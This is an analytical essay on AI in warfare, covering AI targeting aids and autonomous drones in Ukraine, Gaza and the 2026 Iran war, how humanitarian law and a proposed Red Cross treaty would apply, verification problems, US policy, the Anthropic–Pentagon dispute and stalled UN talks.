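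There are two better candidates. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that used an onboard computer to find and select targets by itself. The service had captured examples to examine, so its account of the hardware is probably right. But Saker had a product to advertise, Ukraine's military had a reason to make Russian weapons sound sinister, and neither claim identified a particular strike that an outsider could check. Both sides have probably used autonomous weapons at least occasionally, but it is unknown how often they have done so or how civilians were affected.

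### Gaza

Israel's military has been open about using software to produce targets quickly. In November 2023, it described on its website a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Earlier that year, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi had said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 in a day.

The more serious allegations concern Lavender, a system that rates people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. Even so, they said, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a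 name before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. Two of the officers said commanders also accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to review the whole list. Neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of deaths, since the military did not attack everyone on the list, and its attacks on listed people also killed unlisted people in the same buildings.

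The Israeli military denied most of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on how carefully officers checked targets, but they disagree less about the software than they seem to. A program that cross-references phone records and contacts could well produce a ranked list of suspects, even if the military calls it a database. The officers were anonymous and their documents are not public, but all six had direct experience, and the military has not released the records that could prove them wrong.

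Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many of them died in attacks that software had proposed.

### From Syria to Iran with Maven

On the night in 2019 when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, reports that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim that it had harmed civilians, and never released the results of a second review.

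Maven found the vehicle, and a person did the rest. But without Maven, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there. Barisha is perhaps the clearest case of an AI system contributing to civilian deaths, if Shabibi is right and so is the book on which the account of Maven's role relies.

US forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Maven supported almost all the US strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). These rates don't show how long anyone spent checking each target,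 because many officers work at once and analysts had prepared much of the list years earlier.

Reports disagree about Claude's role. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two outlets may disagree because they use "target" to mean different things.

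On the first morning, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156. In Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), the Associated Press called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, though as of September Washington had not publicly accepted this.

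The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. US target records did not reflect the change.

Early reports mostly indicated that AI did not cause the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explained that the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that US analysts had built up over decades and military lawyers examine. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. Computer vision could have compared old and new satellite images, but normally only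 if a reviewer had flagged something odd.

Later reports described a larger role for software in the strike on the Iranian school. A Bloomberg investigation in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter's summary of that investigation, mentions only AI as a cause in its headline.

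凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the US reports, describes how intelligence analysts noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated general warnings to re-verify old data, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

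These accounts are largely consistent. Human analysts put the site on the list and failed to take it off, so software almost certainly did not originate the mistake. But some of the people who might have caught it seem to have assumed that the software would. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it automation bias. AI was therefore probably a contributing cause at Minab but not the main one.

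But Albergotti also argues that better use of AI might have saved the children, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings and a systematic comparison of satellite images could have revealed its new walls and entrance.

### Mostly targeting aids

Three of the six wartime cases since 2019 described here involve targeting aids (Barisha, Gaza and Iran). The other three (the Kargu-2 in Libya, the Ukrainian Scout and the Russian V2U) are only claimed to involve autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Tens of thousands of Ukrainian drones with AI guidance for the final approach belong to neither group.

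Almost all the evidence of harm to civilians concerns the targeting aids. None of the three claims about autonomous weapons involves a publicly confirmed civilian death. The best-documented deaths from a largely automatic weapon are still those of the three airmen killed in 2003 by the Patriot, which was not AI in the modern sense. Landmines, which Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions as simple autonomous weapons, kill and injure thousands of people a year, most of them civilians. They are a good reason to worry about weapons that nobody is watching, but they contain no AI.

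Premise 1, that AI systems in use now cause or enable serious harm, is therefore reasonably well supported for targeting aids, if "enable" includes helping an army strike targets faster than it can check them. The harm from autonomous weapons is mostly anticipated, with good reason. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, cite Ukraine and Gaza as examples of AI's growing role in targeting, then regret the lack of global control on autonomous weapons. But a rule that covered only autonomous weapons would have changed nothing in Gaza or at Minab.

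### Why it is hard to blame a machine

The physical evidence left by a strike does not show whether an officer or a program chose the target. Just Security, a US law and policy site, recounts that munitions experts recognised fragments at Minab consistent with a US Tomahawk cruise missile. The fragments helped to establish whose missile it was, but they could not show how the school came to be on a target list. With drones, even identifying the weapon may not show whether a person was controlling it. The Kargu-2, for example, can be flown by a pilot or steer itself, and it leaves the same wreckage in both cases.

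An investigator would need the software's record of the target, including who or what proposed it, which warnings appeared, who approved it and how long they looked at it. Armies hold those records. Members of the US Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on Minab in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the findings were still secret in late November. Maven's part in the Barisha attack became public only in 2026, seven years later, and the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is still classified.

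Accounts of what a machine did in war, including leaks, deserve some suspicion because the people who give them have their own reasons to credit or blame it. Manufacturers may exaggerate what a drone can do alone, then play it down when someone accuses it of killing people. An official may blame human error to protect a software programme, while an officer who approved a bad strike may blame the software.

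### Would people have done better?

Even a complete record of harm from AI-assisted strikes would not show whether the same army would have killed fewer civilians without the software. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor compares this with Minab, noting that investigators blamed the error on an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

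Even full human control doesn't protect civilians when the operator intends to harm them. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots in Ukraine's Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians, which it called a crime against humanity.

Albergotti suggests that autonomous weapons could turn out like self-driving cars, which still have some horrific accidents but fewer than human drivers. This is possible, but harder to check for weapons. A regulator can compare self-driving cars' crashes per mile with those of ordinary traffic, whereas armies rarely publish how many strikes each targeting method produced or whom those strikes killed.

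Shabibi tried to make such a comparison for Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The headline goes further and links Maven's arrival to an increase in harm. But Donald Trump had loosened the rules for US strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the strikes became more frequent, which could explain an increase even if Maven had no effect. The finding counts against confident claims that AI makes bombing more humane, but it is only weak evidence that AI makes bombing worse.

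Software could lower the error rate and still lead to more mistaken strikes on civilians, because it also changes the number of strikes. Suppose an air force makes 1,000 strikes and mistakenly hits civilians in 4% of them, or 40. If software halves the error rate but lets the air force strike three times as often, it mistakenly hits civilians in 60 strikes. That might be worthwhile if the extra strikes ended the war sooner, but in Iran they had not done so nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, the US commander was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

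Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that go unchallenged, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same error faster. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, similarly blames Minab on the Pentagon abandoning practices designed to prevent such mistakes. If that is right, some remedies would help whether or not AI was involved, such as keeping target records up to date, giving reviewers enough time and investigating every credible report of civilian deaths. Software could help with all three, but Lewis told O'Connor that militaries lack tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

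## What would new rules on autonomous weapons add to existing law?

International humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so a treaty on them would reduce harm only if it banned attacks that existing law permits or made armies more likely to obey that law. One way to find out whether it would is to apply both sets of rules to the same weapon.

Suppose a commander launches a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds during the next two hours in a 10 km by 10 km square of countryside. The drone carries one warhead, and the square contains a village and a main road. The commander doesn't know which vehicle the drone will hit, when it will hit it, or who will be nearby.

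### What the law already requires

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes the existing duties in detail in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Someone using an autonomous weapon can judge its strikes only before switching it on, whereas a soldier with a rifle can judge each shot just before firing. The ICRC therefore argues that the user must make sure that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in its operating area and at any time until it stops. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack begins when the commander activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC favors activation because only people can make the legal judgment, and no person takes part after that point.

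The duty of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Tanks and troop carriers are military objectives "by nature", whatever they are doing, while a farm truck is one only while soldiers are using it. The drone's target list therefore fits this rule better than most. But the drone could mistake an armoured ambulance, or an armoured car carrying peacekeepers or journalists, for a target. A tank's crew may also be trying to surrender, which even people find hard to judge, since some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk.

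The drone will also make mistakes, and the share of its matches that are wrong depends on what else is in the square. Suppose the square holds 10 enemy armoured vehicles and 500 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises 95% of the armour but mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for armour. If the drone flew over all of them, it would average 9.5 correct matches and 5 false ones, so about a third of its matches would be civilian. If eight of the armoured vehicles then left, it would average 1.9 correct matches and still 5 false ones, so almost three quarters would be civilian, even though the software was just as accurate. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack, and therefore illegal, to activate such a weapon where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

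*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is easy to judge for a tank alone in a field but harder if the tank is parked against the wall of a clinic, and the drone would attack it in either place. The advantage can also change, since destroying a tank matters less once its army has begun to retreat. Some states, including Britain, France and the United States, weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several drones sent against the radars of one air-defence system. If the drone is looking for any armour it can find, the commander has to justify each possible strike separately.

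Attackers must also take all feasible *precautions*. They have to check that a target is military, choose weapons that will harm fewer civilians, warn people when circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If refugees start down the main road after 40 minutes, the commander may have to recall the drone, and if it can't be reached, perhaps should have used a different weapon. The ICRC argues that the law may require commanders to choose a weapon that allows people to intervene, such as a drone with a pilot watching the video, where one is feasible. A timer that disarms the drone after two hours helps, but doesn't fulfil the duty by itself.

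States that have joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties on how armies may fight, must conduct a *legal review* of each new weapon. The United States has not joined, but its policy requires such reviews. Reviewers of an autonomous drone would need to know what triggers it to attack and how often it is wrong, and they would have to repeat the review if an update changed how it selects targets. But each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results.

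On the ICRC's reading, the commander may launch the drone over empty desert where only enemy armour could trigger it. To launch it over this village and road, the commander would need very good grounds for thinking that civilian vehicles won't set it off. This reading is already strict, but governments don't have to accept it. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) pointed out that states can hold different views about how the general rules apply while no agreement deals specifically with these weapons.

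### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has asked states for a binding instrument since 2021, and repeated its call to act on 18 November in the statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026). It proposes two prohibitions, and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

| Proposed rule | Would the drone comply? | Does existing law already require this? |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Unclear: it depends on the software and the tests | Largely, through the ban on indiscriminate weapons |
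| No weapons designed or used to target people directly | Yes, although the strike may kill a vehicle's crew | No, but surrendering and wounded soldiers have protection |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Yes, if it can tell a tank from an armoured ambulance | No: a truck carrying troops is a lawful target |
| Limit how long and over what area the weapon operates | It has limits, but a treaty might set lower ones | Only as far as the other duties demand |
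| Limit the scale of use, including the number of strikes | Yes, with one warhead | Only as far as the other duties demand |
| Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | No, because of the village and the road | No: the law tolerates civilian harm that is not excessive |
| Let a person supervise, intervene and switch it off in time, as far as feasible; otherwise it must destroy or disable itself | Yes, with a working radio link, or with a self-destruct device if a link isn't feasible | Partly, through the duty to call off unlawful attacks |

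Only one rule clearly prohibits the drone, and it would not prohibit it in an empty desert. The proposal is therefore far from a ban on autonomous weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles at sea could comply, and so could a munition that seeks out and attacks military radars away from towns. The proposal also does not cover AI targeting aids or drones that home in on a target a pilot has already chosen.

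The effect of the first rule depends on how strictly "sufficiently" is read. Modern image-recognition software learns from examples, and its makers often can't explain why it labelled one photograph a tank and another a tractor, though they can measure how often it is right. If users must be able to explain each match, the rule would ban nearly every drone that finds targets by camera, but if a good test record is enough, it would ban little that a careful army would want to buy. The ICRC leans towards the strict reading. It lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects, and it thinks weapons that keep learning after launch are probably already illegal.

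The ICRC also acknowledges that rigorous legal reviews should already lead to many of these limits. In a 2021 speech, its then president, Peter Maurer, set out the ICRC's view that new rules should both clarify existing law and add to it. Clearer rules would be useful in themselves, because an officer in a hurry can check a two-hour limit more reliably than weigh an unknown strike against an unknown number of bystanders. But three of the rules would also forbid attacks that are lawful now. An autonomous drone could not attack a lone soldier in a trench, a truck that an army had borrowed to move troops, or a tank with any civilians nearby.

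The rule about civilians would protect the most people but has the most serious drawbacks. Suppose a tank at the edge of the village is shelling it. The rule would forbid sending the drone, so the defenders might use artillery instead, which could kill more villagers. Read literally, the rule would also forbid using an automatic gun to shoot down missiles over a city, where people need it most. Negotiators would probably have to allow exceptions for defence, and armies would then argue about what counts as defensive.

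The ban on autonomous weapons that target people has greater benefits relative to its drawbacks. It is simple to state, and it covers decisions that software handles worst. The ICRC notes that sensors may struggle to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one picking it up to shoot. The ban would mainly disadvantage armies short of soldiers, which might want machines to defend trenches against infantry. These armies could still use piloted drones where jamming didn't prevent it.

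The harm from autonomous weapons is still mostly anticipated, so the case for a treaty is mostly about prevention. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that it considers the foreseeable effects of weapons not yet deployed. The precedents it favours are an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and a 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. States adopted both before the weapons reached the battlefield. These precedents are encouraging, but they were fairly easy to agree on, because armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers would have done. Armies would find it much harder to replace an autonomous drone that can keep fighting despite jamming.

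Landmines are a closer comparison, since a mine also stays inactive until something triggers it. States restricted mines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Casualties then fell sharply, although major military powers did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the ban because of the threat from Russia. So a treaty of this kind can save many lives even if the most powerful armies refuse to sign, but members may leave when they feel they need the weapon. This is enough to support premise 3, that international rules *could* reduce the harm with acceptable drawbacks, at least for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it is weaker support for the full proposal.

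### Responsibility, dignity, escalation and mass attack

Some arguments for new rules go beyond the details of existing law. If the drone destroys a school bus, it may be hard to find anyone to punish, because the commander did not choose the bus, the programmer was far from the war, and software can't be imprisoned. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). The usual reply is that the commander remains accountable for choosing to launch the drone. This is convincing if the commander was reckless, for example by launching it without knowing what could trigger a strike, but less so if the commander followed the manual and the software failed, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. In that case perhaps no individual would be responsible, though the state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack.

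This gap in responsibility already exists with guided bombs, which also malfunction, but autonomy widens it. Fixed limits would narrow it, because a prosecutor could more easily prove that an officer ignored a two-hour maximum than that the officer misjudged a risk.

The argument from dignity concerns how people die as well as how many. In their joint appeal of 2023, the UN and the ICRC called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross. On this view, a machine that matches a person to a profile treats a human life as data, and no one considers whether that person should die. A sceptic can reply that an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider its victims individually either, and that victims would care more about surviving than about whether the weapon was dignified. The proposed ban would also let a machine select a tank and kill the crew inside,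 which is hard to square with a principle about human dignity. But people who reject the dignity argument can still support the ban because machines are bad at recognising surrender.

Some also worry that leaders will start wars more readily if using machines puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk. That is plausible, but it applies equally to cruise missiles and piloted drones, and protecting soldiers is also a benefit. The Red Cross rules would do little about it, since they govern how armies fight and not whether countries go to war.

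Escalation is a more specific danger of autonomy. If two sides' machines respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm could become a battle before any officer understands what is happening. In a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the US think tank RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One wargame is weak evidence, and the players knew that nobody would die. Requiring supervision would help only if the supervisor had time to act. Military hotlines, or a rule that machines may shoot down incoming weapons but not strike back, might do more.

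The danger of cheap mass attack comes from removing the pilot. An attack with 1,000 piloted drones takes hundreds of trained people, some of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If software selected the targets, a handful of people could launch all 1,000. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has warned that such drones could become cheap weapons of mass destruction that can pick out a particular kind of person. A treaty could reduce the supply of these drones even if terrorists ignored it, because most terrorists can't build 1,000 reliable drones and would need to buy or steal them. The chemical weapons ban didn't stop a Japanese cult from making nerve gas and killing more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it has led states to destroy stockpiles that could have killed far more. A ban on targeting people and a limit on the scale of use would both address the danger of mass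 attack.

### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that robots could eventually behave better in war than people do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he wrote that a robot can wait until it is certain before firing because it does not have to protect itself. It also doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any strike that broke rules coded into it.

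Arkin's claim is about what robots might do after much more research. He did not think the robots of the time were good enough, and he later supported a moratorium until they were. If he is right, a permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Existing law might require commanders to use these robots, since they must choose the feasible weapon that harms the fewest civilians.

The main difficulty is that the ethical governor can only apply rules to the data from its sensors. A rule against shooting people who surrender is useless if the software can't recognise a surrender. Some atrocities are also committed on orders rather than out of panic or anger. An army that wants to kill civilians can leave the governor out of its drones, which will then carry out orders that a soldier might refuse.

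An army could settle part of the disagreement by flying piloted and autonomous drones over the same mix of military and civilian vehicles and counting the mistakes. Arkin's case is probably strongest for vehicles in open country, which the Red Cross proposal would mostly allow machines to attack anyway. It is weakest for people on foot, whom the proposal would put off limits. The two positions conflict most over military vehicles in towns, where a good machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened gunner but also has the most opportunities to make a terrible one.

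### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos and take samples at a chemical plant, but autonomy lies mainly in software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. An inspector would learn what such a weapon can do, but not how its operators will use it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to hitting it, should be treated as a weapon system. If that is right, an inspector at a drone factory may not be looking at the part that selects the targets.

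Inspectors couldn't rely on reading a drone's code to learn whether it selects its own targets. Governments would hesitate to show the code to rivals, who might learn how to fool the drone, and technicians could install a different version after the inspectors left. Watching the battlefield is unreliable too. A drone that hits its target through heavy jamming may have selected the target itself, but a pilot may have marked it earlier or steered the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

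Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, suggested a way round the problem in 2013. For every strike, the army would store a record of the sensor data, the target and the person who authorised the attack. A mathematical function would turn this record into a short code called a hash, which the army would immediately deposit with an international body. The hash reveals nothing about the strike, but if anyone later changes the record, the changed version will produce a different hash. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the original record and check it against the hash.

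Stored records would probably catch habitual cheats better than occasional ones. Suppose each illegal strike independently has a 2% chance of exposure. One strike would almost certainly go unnoticed, but after 35 the chance that at least one had been exposed would be just over 50%. In the two-state game, that was enough to make cheating unattractive if the other side found out in time. The system still has serious weaknesses. An army could record a false authorisation from the start, deposit nothing and blame jamming, or refuse to hand over the original. Refusal would at least look suspicious, and investigators usually lack even that evidence now.

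Limits on visible features differ because an inspector can check them before anyone fires. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a model. It exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which can detect and attack a single object and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly limit how many munitions one launcher carries or how long an armed drone can stay in the air. A 30-minute battery, for example, would prevent a drone from searching for targets for two hours, whatever software it runs.

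A battery limit would also restrict drones flown by human pilots, who want long flight times too, even though nobody is trying to ban those weapons. It would miss a small, short-range drone that hunts people on a single street. Visible limits are therefore better for preventing mass or long-lasting attacks, while stored records are better for showing who chose a target. A treaty that used both could still miss a good deal of cheating.

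A treaty can work without inspections if states have other reasons to comply. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has no inspectors. But states would have much stronger reasons to cheat on rules for autonomous drones, because these drones can win battles. The lack of a good way to check compliance is probably the most serious technical objection to premise 3 for weapons. It is less serious for the ban on hunting people, because large-scale use would produce many witnesses, wrecked drones and defectors.

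### Is US policy a good enough substitute?

The United States has generally argued that existing law and national policy are enough. This argument has some merit, because the ICRC agrees that existing law already applies, and a badly drafted treaty could ban weapons that spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that US defence leaders have also said the country might have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

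The main national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define those levels. Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or request instructions. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require a new review.

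The drone hunting armoured vehicles would need these approvals because its operator selects only a general type of target. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if the operator has selected a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. The drone would probably be approved if it had performed well in tests. The directive doesn't set a maximum time or area of operation, forbid use near civilians, or rule out targeting people. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

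Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are also exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for others when there is an urgent military need. But the directive has the advantage of already being in force, unlike the Red Cross proposal. It makes officials ask sensible questions about testing and failure before a weapon reaches soldiers, and other countries could copy it without waiting for a treaty.

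Its main weakness is that the government can rewrite it at will. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum calls for controllable, lawful systems, but also for faster adoption of AI. Frequent reviews suit a fast-changing technology, but a rival considering whether to give up a weapon would get little reassurance from an American policy that might change next year.

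Congress could make the policy more durable. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observed that it does not specify what human judgment would involve. Incident reports would be a real improvement because Congress could learn of mistakes that the Pentagon now has little reason to reveal.

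### Can AI companies set the limits?

AI companies can also restrict what armies do with their products, but in 2026 the US government showed how fragile such restrictions are. Anthropic had negotiated with the Pentagon for months over military use of Claude, and accepted every lawful national-security use except fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published on 26 February, the company's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon had said it would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use". He wrote that it had also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for US adversaries.

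The next day Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering that designation, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). A formal letter followed on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the action legally unsound and said the company would challenge it in court. He added that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

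Anthropic's limit on weapons applied to fully autonomous ones, not to targeting aids such as Maven, which US forces used when they went to war against Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. Amodei objected that the guardrails fully autonomous weapons need "don't exist today", and the company had offered to help make the systems more reliable. He also accepted that operational decisions belong to the military.

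The government had a reasonable argument too. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army needs to know that its tools will work in a crisis. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) finds it ironic that Anthropic had helped argue that advanced AI is dangerously powerful, and the government then replied that something so powerful can't be left to a private company. The June memorandum turned this view into policy. It orders agencies to make sure no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

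Limits that companies set on military use of their products have other weaknesses as a substitute for international rules. An army can change suppliers, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI at about the time it was breaking with Anthropic. A drone that recognises tanks doesn't need a large language model, and a company may not be able to see what soldiers do with its software on a classified network. American companies have no control over the Russian or Chinese armies. At best, such limits delay one government's use of one product, which can still be useful if it gives engineers time to find faults.

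The dispute also bears on whether existing law is enough. If the law clearly prohibited fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic would not have needed an exception for them, because "any lawful use" would already have excluded them. The United States could change what that phrase covers by joining a treaty banning machines from hunting people. The ban would then apply to every company supplying its armed forces, including those that never asked for an exception.

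## Why have years of talks produced no treaty on autonomous weapons?

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two more years writing "an instrument" on these weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Most members favoured a binding agreement before that week's conference, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but any single member can block a CCW decision.

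### From a UN report to a draft text

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to suspend the development of "lethal autonomous robotics" until they agreed on rules. That November the CCW's members asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings between 2014 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. Most of these experts are diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments. The UN cancelled the Group's first session, planned for August 2017, because some states had not paid their dues.

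The Group's best-known product is a list of 11 guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They created no new duties. The last principle calls the CCW an appropriate forum because it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian concerns. Governments that wanted to keep the subject there could now cite a text that every member had accepted.

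CCW members hold a review conference about every five years. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported that members at the December 2021 conference agreed to keep talking but not to start negotiating a treaty. Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States. In a joint statement published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021), states including Switzerland, South Africa and Sweden said that the Group had made real progress that year but that its final result "disappointed us deeply".

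The members then told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reprinted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they replaced this with a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The Group had three years, its longest mandate so far, though the members hoped for a result before the end of 2025, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament.

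By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had a draft. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon much as most campaigners do. It also proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported in March 2026. The diplomats had therefore made progress on definitions, which outsiders often assume are the main obstacle. But their agreement was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", and it left the legal nature of the instrument open.

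That understanding let any member reopen a passage at the last minute. According to a United Nations transcript, the Group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the Group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards before the adoption, including provisions on ethics and oversight. The Post cited three sources and documents it had seen.

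### Resolutions and voluntary declarations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so the military powers can't block it, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour, while Russia and India voted against. A second resolution a year later led to consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW.

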